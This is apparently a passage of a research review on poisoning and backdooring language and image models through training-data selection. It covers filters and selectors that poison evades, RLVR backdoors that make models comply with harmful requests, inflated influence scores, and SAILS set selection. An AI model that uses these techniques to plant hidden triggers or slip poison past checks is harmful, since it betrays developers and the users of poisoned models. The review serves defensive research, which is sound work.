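| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% | 63% |
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% | 60% |
| Word frequency, basic | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% | 63% |
| Word frequency, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% | 61% |
| Judge, basic | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% | 54% |
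| Judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% | 33% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% | 50% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% | 63% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% | 58% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% | 57% |
| Trained classifier | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% | 32% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. For example, removing data at random, which shouldn't matter, lowered the UK result by ten points. Only paraphrasing and the trained classifier clearly reduced the average, and the attack still worked for most targets with either one.

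The classifier was weak, picking the right category out of five only 30 to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the Stalin poison best, which may be why that attack failed completely. A shortage of training data doesn't explain the failure, because more examples remained for Stalin than for Reagan or the UK. A real developer wouldn't have samples of the poison to train a classifier on.

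The word-frequency filters and judges had little effect because none deleted more than 6% of the poisoned examples. The basic word-frequency filter was set to allow about 5% of clean data to be deleted by mistake, so deleting 4 to 5% of the poison was no better than chance. The basic versions of both caught every example in a standard backdoor dataset with a rare word as its trigger, which shows that the filters did work. However, the judge was at a disadvantage because the researchers had used the same language model to screen out revealing answers when they made the data.

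### How much of the data was poisoned

In the main experiments, every example in the dataset was poisoned. This is realistic if a developer gets the whole dataset from a malicious supplier, but not if the attacker is one of many contributors.

It also makes the test rather unfair to the representation-based detectors, which look for a group of examples that differs from the majority. Here there was no clean majority, so their poor results are not good evidence that they would miss a small amount of this poison in a mostly clean dataset. The test was fairer to the judges and the informed word-frequency filter, which didn't need clean examples in the same dataset.

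The attack's success also depended on the share of poisoned data. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones was about as effective as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. This differs from the backdoors that needed only about 250 documents regardless of dataset size. A developer could therefore weaken Phantom Transfer by adding clean data, if they had enough data they trusted. The researchers also made a backdoored version, with half of the data poisoned, in which mentions of Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism. This version survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing.

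*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) provides the closest evidence for smaller amounts of poison. In the paper, an attacker contributes ordinary-looking maths examples that make the trained model more likely to repeat other contributors' questions. With 50 poisoned examples among about 5,000 clean ones, one model reproduced 8.8% of those questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

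They tested three text anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on a mixture with about 2% poison. Most configurations found no poison. The best detector found 39% of the poisoned answers, and 63% of what it flagged was clean. The detectors missed most of the poison even though they had a clean majority to compare it against, but both the poison and the detectors differed from those in Phantom Transfer.

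Changing poison to evade a filter can weaken the attack. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a removal filter for datasets of captioned images and tests it against attackers who know how it works. In one case, changing both images and text reduced the share of poison that the filter caught to 1%, but the attack's success rate without any filter also fell, from 87% to 8%. For another attack, the filter caught only 13% of the evasive poison, and the success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. The filter also missed the poison at all four poisoning rates tested below 5%, and low rates are the ones an outside contributor is most likely to achieve.

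### What audits found after training

Draganov and colleagues also checked whether a developer could notice the attack by examining the trained model. Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model questions another, gave the models poisoned to favour Reagan about the same scores as a clean model.

Asking the models about their favourite things and their loyalties worked better. A language model that judged the answers reported something wrong in every test of the poisoned models, compared with 30% for the clean model. But it often couldn't tell what was wrong, and mentioned Reagan in at most 40% of its explanations. The judge never identified the backdoor in the four backdoored models, though direct questions made it suspicious in 80% of tests of Gemma. For the other three, it was suspicious in 0 to 20% of tests, compared with 10% for a clean model.

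An ordinary benchmark might have given a better warning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on Gemma's clean data, but 23 to 36% after training on poison that Gemma had written. The drop was smaller when GPT-4.1 had written the poison. A developer wouldn't have the clean version for comparison, but might well reject a dataset that made their model this much worse.

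### Removing outliers and seeking them

A difficulty-based selector selects much the same examples that Koh and colleagues' loss filter deletes, so a developer who uses both has to decide which to run first. Li and colleagues note that many published training pipelines use a broadly similar combination of quality-based selection and filters for harmful content. But there seems to be no published experiment that runs poison through an outlier filter and then a difficulty-based selector, so the following is partly inference.

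The order of deleting and selecting matters even if both steps use the same score. Suppose a developer ranks 50,000 examples from highest loss to lowest. Deleting the top 5% and then selecting the top 7,500 of the rest leaves examples 2,501 to 10,000 for training. Selecting the top 7,500 first and then deleting the top 5% of those leaves examples 376 to 7,500. Selecting first keeps 2,125 of the 2,500 highest-loss examples, which are also the easiest for an attacker to produce.

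Removing outliers first forces the attacker to aim for a range of scores instead of the highest possible score, much like staying below the IFD cutoff. Hitting that range should be harder for an attacker who has only a rough surrogate.

Another reason to remove outliers first is that many removal filters estimate what is normal from the data they receive. After selection, that data consists mostly of hard examples, so hard poison looks more ordinary. If selection has also raised the poisoning rate, the poison can shift the filter's estimate. On the handwritten digits, 3% poison had almost no effect, but Koh and colleagues report that with 30% poison, their earlier attack raised the error by 39 percentage points by moving the class averages that the slab filter relies on. A removal filter that works on the original pool might therefore fail on the selected data.

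An attacker might still get poison through both steps if the steps use different models. The loss filter scores examples with a model that has already trained on the poison, while an IFD selector uses one that has seen only a small part of the pool, if any. Poison like the office emails described above could therefore have a high loss under the selector's model and a low loss under the filter's. Koh and colleagues showed that such examples exist for linear classifiers, but it is unknown whether an attacker could write them for a language model. Poison designed only to have a high loss would probably do badly, as it did against Koh and colleagues' loss filter.

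Phantom Transfer has the opposite problem, because its examples look ordinary enough to pass removal filters but a selector may discard them for being ordinary. The attack was strongest with open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, whose answers are usually harder to predict than answers to factual questions. A difficulty-based selector might therefore favour the more potent examples, but Draganov and colleagues didn't measure the examples' difficulty scores.

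## Can poisoned examples be made to look difficult or uncertain?

Difficulty-based selectors tend to discard ordinary backdoor examples, because models learn backdoors quickly. To recognise cats, a network has to learn what they look like in many poses and against many backgrounds. If an attacker adds the same small pattern to 2,500 photographs and labels them all "aeroplane", the network only has to learn to associate that pattern with the label.

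The network soon becomes almost certain about these photographs, so their entropy falls close to zero. Many clean photographs still have high entropy at this stage, so a selector based on uncertainty will mostly choose clean ones.

### Using uncertainty as a defence

Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) based a defence on this tendency in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*. A coreset is a small subset of a dataset that a developer trains on instead of the whole.

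The first experiments tested existing scores on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison. Against Blend, a backdoor whose trigger is a faint second image laid over the photograph, selecting by entropy or margin left less than 5% poison, but the amount varied a lot between runs. Late in training, the model's confidence is high on nearly every example, so the gap between clean and poisoned examples shrinks and the ranking depends heavily on chance. The error norm, EL2N, worked fairly well against Blend but failed against WaNet, a backdoor whose trigger is a slight warping of the image.

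Averaging the entropy over many passes through the data makes the ranking more stable. Suppose a poisoned image has entropies of 0.1, 0.05, 0.6 and 0.05 in four passes, and a hard clean image has 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. A selector that used only the third pass would prefer the poisoned image, but the averages are 0.2 and 0.45. This average is the *cumulative entropy*:

cumulative entropy = (1/T) × (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T)

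H₁ to H_T are the example's entropies in T passes, each rescaled so that the least uncertain example in that pass gets 0 and the most uncertain gets 1. The full defence works as follows:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset for ten passes. Use the average entropy of the correctly classified examples as a cutoff, and count the examples above it to decide how many to keep.
2. Train for 40 more passes. After each one, train briefly on softened labels for the uncertain examples, which keeps the model unsure about them, and then record every example's entropy.
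3. Keep the examples with the highest cumulative entropy, and train a new model on them from scratch.

The softened labels widen the gap between clean and poisoned examples, which matters most for backdoors that the model learns slowly.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested the defence on CIFAR-10 against eight backdoors, which succeeded at least 95% of the time without any defence. The defence reduced the average success rate to 1.8% and left accuracy on clean images almost unchanged at 94.4%. Each of five earlier defences let at least one of the backdoors succeed more than 60% of the time.

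The defence kept about 55% of the images, and at most 0.54% of those were poisoned. The highest share came from Adaptive Blend, which splits its trigger into pieces and shows only some of them in each training image. Roughly 150 of its 2,500 poisoned images (6%) survived the filter, and the backdoor then worked 5.7% of the time.

When only 1% of the dataset was poisoned, the model learned the backdoor more slowly and slightly more of the poison got past the defence, though the attack success rate stayed below 5%. This is a little worrying, because an outside contributor is likely to control only a small share of the data. The only tests on text used small models that classify short passages by sentiment. After the defence, a backdoor triggered by a rare word succeeded 4.9% of the time, and one triggered by sentence structure succeeded 12.7%.

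A difficulty score doesn't automatically give developers of language models this protection. Poisoned examples become easy only after a model has trained on them, but selectors for instruction data usually score examples before that training, when a poisoned answer may still be hard to predict.

### Five attempts to defeat the defence

Zhao and Wressnegger also tested five kinds of adaptive attacker, who know how the defence works and try to make the poison harder to learn.

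The most obvious approach is to poison the images that already have the highest cumulative entropy. In a more elaborate version, the attacker first poisons half of the dataset, then repeatedly retrains a model and restores the poisoned images that are easiest for the model. Both versions require an attacker who can see and alter the whole dataset.

Another attacker poisons images from only one class, so that the poison differs from the rest of the data. A third runs the selector first, poisons the half that the selector keeps, and publishes only that half, so the developer has few easy clean images to discard. A fourth divides the poison among four triggers, so that each one appears less often in training. The last gives some poisoned images random labels, which makes the link between the trigger and the target class less reliable.

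The attack success rates below are ranges across the backdoors tested:

| Adaptive attack | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Poison the most uncertain images | 79–100% | 1–12% |
| Search repeatedly for uncertain images | 91–100% | 1–3% |
| Poison a single class | not reported | under 5% on average |
| Publish only a poisoned coreset | 72–98% | 1–4% |
| Mix four triggers | 76–100% | 0.5–2% |
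| Random labels on 10% of the poison | 66–99% | 1–14% |
| Random labels on 30% of the poison | 34–92% | 3–16% |
| Random labels on 50% of the poison | 33–79% | 9–30% |

Making the poison harder to learn usually weakened the backdoor. When the attacker poisoned the most uncertain images, WaNet's success rate without any defence fell to 79%. Those images have confusing features of their own, which make the trigger harder to learn.

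Random labels helped the attacker most. With half of the poison labelled at random, a backdoor whose trigger changes from image to image succeeded 30% of the time despite the defence, up from about 1%. Without the defence, the same change reduced its success rate from nearly 100% to 71%. An attacker who knew the developer used this defence would accept that loss. But people can easily spot random labels, so the attack would be risky if anyone checked the images.

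Publishing a poisoned coreset barely helped the backdoors, but it left the defence with less spare data to discard, and the developer's model lost one to two percentage points of accuracy on clean images.

Attackers have had the most success against uncertainty-based selection by adjusting the images themselves to raise the entropy, but none of the five attackers did this.

### Images altered to look uncertain

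*Active learning* reduces the cost of labelling. A developer with a large pool of unlabelled examples pays people to label only those the current model is least certain about. The model trains on the newly labelled examples, and the process repeats.

In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe ALA, an attack on active learning. The attacker has a copy of the developer's current model and can alter some images before they enter the pool. People then label the images correctly, so the poison has to be clean-label. If the attacker wants the trigger to make the model predict "cat", they add it to photographs of cats.

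The attacker starts with photographs of the target class that the model already classifies with low confidence. Adding the trigger can raise that confidence, so a program makes many versions of each photograph with small changes such as noise, blur or different brightness. It adds the trigger to each version, keeps the one with the highest prediction entropy, and repeats the process on that version.

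The main experiment used about 10,000 distorted CIFAR-10 images that the model had misclassified, of which 0.5%, or about 50, were poisoned. The developer selected 1% of the pool in each of ten rounds. The table shows the results before and after the attacker optimised the images, averaged over all ten possible target classes:

| Selection rule | Poison selected in first round | Final attack success |
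|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6% → 0.8% | 14.6% → 16.4% |
| Entropy | 23.8% → 89.4% | 29.7% → 43.7% |
| Margin | 4.6% → 32.4% | 21.0% → 30.0% |
| Least confidence | 23.8% → 95.8% | 27.1% → 48.2% |

*Least confidence* selects the images whose most likely label has the lowest probability. When the researchers forced all the poison into the first round, the attack succeeded 46.0% of the time. Optimised poison did about as well when it had to be selected by entropy or least confidence. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

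The attack was weaker against margin-based selection, probably because the attacker had optimised a different score. If a model gives one label a probability of 0.3 and seven others 0.1 each, the entropy is high, at 1.97, but the margin between the top two labels is 0.2. An image that the model splits evenly between two labels has an entropy of only 0.69 but a margin of 0, so a margin-based selector would choose it over the first. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their exact score secret or to combine several, as Zhi and colleagues suggest.

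An 89.4% survival rate also means that about 45 of the first 100 images sent for labelling were poisoned, all from one class. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, a person labelling that batch might well notice the imbalance. The experiments don't test this because they used the datasets' existing labels instead of human labellers.

The attack could fail even when the poisoned examples were selected. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, a different trigger reached an overall survival rate of 67% under entropy selection with 1% poison, but the attack success rate was only 10%, the same as random guessing among ten digits. It was no higher when the researchers forced all the poison into the training set, so the trigger was too weak for that dataset. On CIFAR-10, the same trigger had a 55% success rate when forced in at 0.5% poison. Under entropy selection, optimised images achieved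 only 25%, although 81% of them were selected. The alterations that raised their entropy may have partly hidden the trigger.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, entropy selection mostly avoided the poisoned images when that trigger was not optimised. It chose none of them in the first round and 2% over all ten rounds, compared with 13% for random selection. With the optimised trigger, it chose 61% in the first round.

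### Why uncertainty attracted poison in one study and excluded it in the other

Entropy selection removed nearly all the poison in Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments but chose most of it in ALA, probably mainly because the scores were computed at different stages of training. ALA's poison entered the pool before the model had trained on any image with the trigger, so the model had not learned a shortcut that would make those images easy. In Zhao and Wressnegger's coreset defence, the model trained on the poison for many passes while the selector recorded the poison's entropy.

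ALA's results fit this explanation. Under entropy selection, nearly all the poisoned images that the model selected were chosen in the first round. Zhi and colleagues suggest that training changed the model's decision boundaries, so the remaining poisoned images were less uncertain than when the attacker optimised them.

A developer could therefore make difficulty-based selection safer by scoring examples with a model that has already trained on the pool. This would defeat the purpose of active learning, since someone would have to label the whole pool first. It is more practical for instruction data, which already comes with answers, but the developer would still have to train on the full pool before selecting from it. Nobody appears to have tested cumulative entropy against images optimised like ALA's, or against instruction data written to score highly.

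### Why ALA needs the victim's model

ALA stopped working when the attacker didn't have the developer's actual model. Zhi and colleagues optimised the images on a surrogate with a different architecture, and on one with the same architecture but a different random starting point. In both cases, the selection rate and attack success rate fell to about the level of random selection. Standard techniques for making attacks transfer between models, such as optimising against several models at once, didn't help.

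Two models can agree on almost every label and still be uncertain about different images. A model is uncertain about an image near its decision boundary, where a small change to the image would alter the predicted label. Random differences in training put this boundary in a slightly different place in each model. The attacker's program moves an image towards the surrogate model's boundary, so the surrogate might be split 50 to 50 between two labels while the developer's model is 95% sure of one.

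This greatly limits the threat to a developer who keeps the model private. The threat is greater for developers who score data with a public model, as many selectors for instruction data do, because the attacker can use an exact copy. Difficulty scores for text may also transfer better than those for images, since there is some evidence that weak and strong language models give similar IFD scores.

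### Prompts that a model solves half the time

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a model on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or coding problems with tests. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the program gives correct answers a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The natural measure of a prompt's difficulty is its *pass rate*, the share of answers that are correct.

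A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the answers in the group are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Developers therefore have a good reason to drop prompts that the model always or never solves.

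The most useful prompts are those with the most varied rewards. Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability p, so that the average reward is p. A correct answer, which has probability p, differs from the average by 1 − p. A wrong answer, which has probability 1 − p, differs from it by p. The variance is the average of the squared differences:

variance = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)²

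The last squared term can't be negative, so the variance is greatest at p = ½, where that term is zero. The variance there is 0.25, compared with 0.09 at a pass rate of 0.1 and 0 at a pass rate of 0 or 1. In a group of eight answers, the chance that all the rewards are the same, which wastes the group, is 43% at a pass rate of 0.1 but less than 1% at a pass rate of 0.5.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success a larger advantage, but the sum of the absolute advantages in a group is still greatest at a pass rate of one half. For G answers with pass rate p, that sum is 2G√(p(1 − p)).

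Pass rates are unusually convenient for an attacker because a pass rate near one half both keeps a prompt in the training set and gives it the most influence on the model. With images, by contrast, the changes that made poisoned examples more likely to be selected often weakened the backdoor.

### A backdoor that uses high-variance prompts

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor of this kind. The attacker adds prompts with correct reference answers to the training data, but can't change the program that checks the model's work. Each poisoned prompt combines an ordinary problem with a harmful request, so that the model tends to solve the problem only if it also complies with the request. The program checks only the problem, so it rewards compliance and gives no reward for refusals.

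The researchers chose the prompts by running candidates on several Llama 3 models as surrogates. An attempt scored 1 if the model both solved the problem and complied with the harmful request, and 0 otherwise. They kept the 200 prompts whose scores had the highest standard deviation, which are those with success rates closest to one half.

These prompts made up about 2% of the training data. Across five models and three types of task (maths, science and coding), the poisoned models complied with 61 to 76% of harmful requests containing the trigger, compared with 9 to 25% for the original models. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe as models trained on clean data. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned prompts, since it worked about as well when the researchers mixed the same number into larger datasets.

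Choosing high-variance prompts made the attack considerably more successful. On three tests of harmful requests, the attack success rates for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were 59%, 65% and 72% with this selection step, and 43%, 48% and 54% without it. Removing the check that the surrogates could sometimes both solve the problem and comply lowered the rates even more, to 9%, 33% and 26%. Training can't reinforce compliance on a prompt that the model always refuses.

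Unlike ALA, the attack transferred well between models. Prompts chosen with Llama models also worked on Qwen and Mistral models. This may be because Guo and colleagues chose whole prompts by their average results on several surrogates, while ALA adjusted each image to suit one model. Another possible reason is that safety-trained models are uncertain about much the same requests.

The researchers didn't test the attack against a developer's pass-rate filter. The poisoned prompts would probably survive a filter that removes only prompts with pass rates of 0 or 1, as long as the developer's model sometimes complies. If the model always refused, the pass rate would be 0 and the filter would remove the prompts before they did any harm. The variation in rewards on the poisoned prompts fell during training as the models learned to comply. A developer who kept measuring pass rates might eventually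 drop the prompts, but by then the model would have learned the backdoor.

A removal filter might do better, because the trigger is a long set of instructions, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge makes it easier to detect than the short phrases in many instruction-tuning attacks. Instruction tuning also produced a similar effect with only about 50 poisoned examples, but the resulting backdoor was less general. On harmful agent and coding tasks unlike those in training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model complied 82% of the time after poisoned reinforcement learning, compared with 39% after instruction tuning with the same number of poisoned examples.

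### Does this kind of training give poison a way in?

Sanderson and colleagues argue that GRPO is essentially robust to poisoned preference data because a program supplies the rewards, so the developer never collects chosen and rejected answers that an attacker could swap. This is correct for preference pairs, but an attacker could still poison the prompts or reference answers. Guo and colleagues' attack used the prompts and left the rewards alone, so switching to verifiable rewards doesn't rule out this kind of attack.

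Sanderson and colleagues also limit their argument to training on computers that the developer trusts. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied decentralised training, in which several participants write answers and share them. A malicious participant can submit a correct answer with something extra in it, such as an irrelevant phrase. GRPO gives the whole answer a single advantage, so training reinforces the phrase along with the correct reasoning. When the attacker supplied a quarter of the answers, nearly all the honest models' answers contained the phrase within 40 training steps. In another version, more than half of the honest models' programs imported a code library that the attacker might control.

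The same formula determines how much poison works best. If the poisoned answers all earn 1 and the others earn 0, the group's pass rate equals c, the share of its answers that are poisoned. The poison's total effect is proportional to √(c(1 − c)), which is greatest when half of the answers are poisoned. When one fifth are poisoned, the effect is still 80% of the maximum. As the honest models improve and earn more rewards, the attacker's answers stand out less and the effect weakens.

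Blagoev and colleagues considered discarding answers with unusual rewards but decided against it, because a model that is just starting to learn a task depends on its rare successes. They had more success with a language model that judged the content of each answer. It accepted fewer than 4% of the poisoned answers in two of the attacks, but rejected about a quarter of the correct, honest ones.

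## Can poisoned examples be made to look influential?

Influence scores look harder to fake than difficulty scores, because an influential example has to push the model in a direction that helps with tasks the developer chose. Researchers have still found several ways to inflate influence scores. Most of these researchers were studying payments to data suppliers, so their attackers wanted money and weren't trying to change the model's behaviour.

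### Inflating scores for money

Wang and colleagues imagined a developer who pays suppliers according to how much their data contributes to the model. For each of many validation examples, the developer finds the 100 training examples with the most influence and pays a fixed amount for each. Examples outside the top 100 earn nothing, so this works much like a selector with a small budget. A supplier's share of the payments equals its share of the top-100 places.

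Suppliers sent data in rounds. In most of the image experiments, the developer had already trained a model on 10,000 images. The attacker then submitted 100 images while other suppliers submitted 900. The attacker couldn't see the training data, the validation data, the model's parameters or anyone's influence scores. The attacker could make only small changes to real images, and the labels stayed correct.

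The *Shadow Attack* assumes that the attacker can collect similar data and knows how the developer trains. The attacker trains several surrogate models on this data and the images they plan to submit, then adjusts those images to increase the dot product between their gradients and the gradients of stand-in validation examples.

The *Outlier Attack* requires much less knowledge. The attacker only queries the developer's current model and alters each image to lower the model's confidence in the correct label. The attack raises the loss and does not use the validation examples.

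The table shows the attacker's payment as a percentage of what the unaltered data would have earned, so 200% means twice as much. The last column shows the effect of random noise of a similar size.

| Data and model | Influence method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, logistic regression | Influence function | 456% | 644% | 99% |
| Smaller digit set, small neural network | Data Shapley | 286% | 195% | not reported |
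| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | TRAK | 417% | 596% | 104% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRAK | 217% | 185% | 132% |
| Shakespeare, NanoGPT | TRAK | not tested | 263% | not reported |

Data Shapley measures how much adding an example to various subsets of the other data improves the model on average. TRAK compares compressed gradients and approximately corrects for curvature. The attacker altered 20 of the 6,274 passages used to train NanoGPT, a small language model.

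The CIFAR-10 results are the least impressive. Random noise alone raised the payment by about a third, so the careful choice of changes explains only part of the Outlier Attack's 185%. But the Shadow Attack worked almost as well on CIFAR-10, at 206%, when the attacker's network was smaller than the developer's. ALA, the attack on active learning, failed completely when its surrogate had a different architecture. Perhaps making a gradient larger transfers between models more easily than placing an image exactly on a decision boundary.

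### Why outliers gain influence

It seems odd that the Outlier Attack works at all, since it never checks whether an image would help with anything. The reason is easiest to see in logistic regression with two classes, where the influence function simplifies to:

influence(z, z′) = ± (1 − p) × (1 − p′) × (x′ · H⁻¹ x)

Here x and x′ are the feature vectors of the training example and the target example, p and p′ are the probabilities the model gives to their recorded labels, and H is the Hessian. The sign is plus if the two labels match and minus if they differ.

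Suppose the model is 95% sure of a training image's correct label, so that 1 − p is 0.05. If the attacker alters the image until the model is only 50% sure, 1 − p rises to 0.5. If the rest of the formula changes little, the image now has ten times as much influence on every target example, so it appears to help a lot where it used to help slightly.

Changing the label would raise 1 − p further, to 0.95, but would also flip the sign, so the image would seem harmful for the targets it used to help. The Outlier Attack therefore leaves labels alone. Wang and colleagues add that a developer can spot wrong labels more easily.

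The attacker tunes the images on the old model, but the developer bases payment on a new one. Wang and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that changing k of n training examples alters the influence scores by an amount proportional to k/n. So if most of the data stays the same between rounds, an image that scores high on the old model should also score high on the new one.

Knowing the exact formula may not matter much either. The Shadow Attack raised a plain dot product, while the developers in the experiments used more elaborate methods. This is a little surprising, because influence formulas can disagree badly about ordinary data. On two image datasets, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) found almost no correlation between the rankings from a one-step estimate and those from the inverse Hessian (0.04 and 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement). A likely reason the attack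 can still work across formulas is that both multiply by the training example's gradient, so a much larger gradient can raise an example's score under either one.

The Outlier Attack should be much weaker against LESS, which ignores the gradient's length, unless the attack's changes also happen to turn the gradient towards the target. The Shadow Attack seems better suited to LESS, but Wang and colleagues tested neither attack on a selector of this kind.

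Other researchers have inflated related scores. A memorization score estimates how much a model's answer on an example depends on having trained on that example. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, inflated these scores for image classifiers using only the model's outputs. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, studied training in which several participants keep their data private and send parameter updates to a server. One participant raised its measured contribution by adding synthetic examples whose gradients resembled the shared model's latest changes. Every participant can see those changes and use them to estimate which update direction will score well.

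None of these attacks carried a harmful payload. The altered images in Wang and colleagues' experiments still had correct labels, and Gao and colleagues required the shared model to stay about as accurate as before. The experiments show that a supplier can get its examples ranked at the top without making the model noticeably worse. A poisoner would also need the examples to teach the model something harmful, and the changes that raise the score might interfere with that, as they seemed to in some of the experiments on uncertain images.

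High influence might also make poisoned examples easier to detect. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses unusually large influence scores to find poisoned summaries, although *Delta-Influence* reports that standard influence methods often fail to trace bad behaviour to the poisoned examples that caused it.

### Changing the model instead of the data

An influence score depends on the model as well as the data, so whoever trains the model can manipulate the score without changing the data. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) studied a dishonest trainer who might be colluding with one of the data suppliers. The trainer doesn't tamper with the training data, the test data or the influence calculation, but looks for parameters that give nearly the same accuracy as an honestly trained model while putting a chosen training example at the top of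 the influence ranking.

Yadav and colleagues used logistic regression on image features from a larger network. While losing at most three percentage points of accuracy, the trainer could move a randomly chosen example to first place in the influence ranking in 64% of attempts on CIFAR-10, 88% on a set of pet photographs and 74% on a set of everyday objects. Simply giving the example more weight in training never moved it to first place. They also proved that some datasets contain examples that no logistic regression model can move to first place.

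An even simpler trick is to multiply all the parameters by a positive constant. In logistic regression this leaves every predicted label, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged, but it changes the model's confidence and so the influence scores. Suppose the model is 73% sure about one example and 95% sure about another. The factors 1 − p are then 0.27 and 0.05, a ratio of nearly 6. Doubling the parameters makes the model 88% and 99.8% sure, and the ratio rises to 48, which gives the less certain example far more relative influence.

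In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a small language model, again in a setting about payments. The developer trained the model further on books by authors it would have to pay, and made it partly forget books that were free to use. The model then had larger gradients on the free books, which took many of the top places in the influence ranking. The authors' share of each dollar fell from 72 cents to 26 under TRAK, and to 60 under another method. The strongest version also reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next word-piece in the authors' books from 68% to 48%.

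A developer has no reason to manipulate their own selector. But many selectors score data with a model someone else published, and a dishonest publisher could in principle adjust that model to favour certain examples. This would be harder with LESS, because the developer briefly trains the scoring model before using it, which might undo the adjustment. Yadav and colleagues left attacks on large models to future work.

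### Choosing which examples to poison

Attackers can also use influence estimates to choose which poisoned examples to submit. An attacker who has 900 candidates but can submit only four wants the four that make the strongest backdoor. An obvious method is to estimate each candidate's influence on the payload and submit the top four.

Muhamed and colleagues compared this method with one they call SAILS, which evaluates whole sets of examples. They first train models on several hundred poison sets and measure how well each backdoor works. They then train a small language model to predict these results from the text of a set, and use it to rank a very large number of new sets. They test only the most promising sets by training models on them, and use the results to improve the predictions.

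The tests of both methods used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and three payloads: refusing harmless requests, printing a destructive computer command, and agreeing to harmful requests. SAILS averaged 77% attack success, 30 percentage points higher than the strongest influence methods.

Part of this lead came from extra trials. SAILS used 1,500 training runs, while the influence methods tested only their ten best sets. When Muhamed and colleagues gave the strongest influence method 1,500 runs as well, its average rose to 56% and the lead shrank to 21 points. An attacker who tested 1,500 random sets and kept the best one also averaged 56%, so with that many trials, the influence scores were on average no better than random selection.

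Influence scores do badly here mainly because they treat a set's strength as the sum of its members' strengths. A more complete formula also includes the effects of pairs and larger groups:

success of a set = baseline + individual effects + pair effects + …

Suppose examples A and B would each add 10 percentage points to attack success alone, and C would add 4. Adding these numbers favours A and B (20 points) over A and C (14 points). But if A and B teach the model nearly the same thing, their pair effect might be −9, so together they would add only 11 points, while if C covers cases that A misses, their pair effect might be +6, so A and C would add 20.

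Muhamed and colleagues saw both effects in the refusal backdoor. Four copies of the best single example gave an attack success rate of 0%. The four examples that did best individually reached 49%, while a set built one example at a time, testing every possible addition, reached 76%. That set's success rate was 0% with two examples and 33% with three, so the value of an example depended heavily on which others were already in the set. The best set also covered varied topics, from astronomy to literature.

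Searching harder for high influence scores could make the attack less effective. On a much smaller model, when the candidate pool grew from 900 to 50,000, the highest total influence score rose but attack success fell from 36% to 16%. SAILS improved from 60% to 68% with the larger pool. Rewriting one example to raise its influence score increased the refusal backdoor's success from 38% to 69%, but left the other two backdoors at 9 to 13%.

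A motivated attacker could run SAILS. Muhamed and colleagues estimate the computing cost at roughly $75 to $150, and the method also worked on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that they could train only through a commercial service. On that model, two poisoned examples among about 200 clean ones gave a 72% attack success rate, compared with an average of 16% for random pairs. Sets chosen for the Llama model transferred less reliably to other models. Out of nine, they beat the best of ten random sets on six models for each of two payloads and on four models for the third.

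These experiments added the poison to the training set without filtering it. They also measured influence on the payload, whereas a developer's selector measures influence on ordinary tasks. An attacker facing a selector would need examples that each score well on the developer's targets and also work together as a backdoor. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that SAILS could penalise sets that a filter would catch, but they haven't tested this.

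### Editing documents that are already there

An attacker might avoid showing the model the intended behaviour. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to find the existing training examples that most affected a chosen prediction. They calculated small edits to these examples that should shift the model towards the attacker's preferred answer, then repeated the last part of training on the edited data. The attacker needs full access to a surrogate model and the ability to change documents in the training set.

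The method worked fairly well on small images. Rosser and colleagues edited 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or about 0.2%, to try to make the model assign a test image to a particular class, and repeated this for 200 test images and all ten classes. The probability of the target class rose in all 2,000 experiments, and the target became the model's top choice in 37% of them, up from 10%. The starting figure is 10% because the model's original answer is always one of the ten targets. Edits made for one type of network sometimes worked on another, but usually much less well.

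Results on language were weak. In one experiment, a small model learned a cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, and Rosser and colleagues tried to make it use the wrong shift. They edited the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which a real attacker couldn't do by changing documents. The edits raised the probability of the wrong answer, but even so, the model still gave the right one a high probability in the example they show. In another experiment, on a small model that writes children's stories, they changed actual words, but the effects were tiny and seldom changed the model's predictions.

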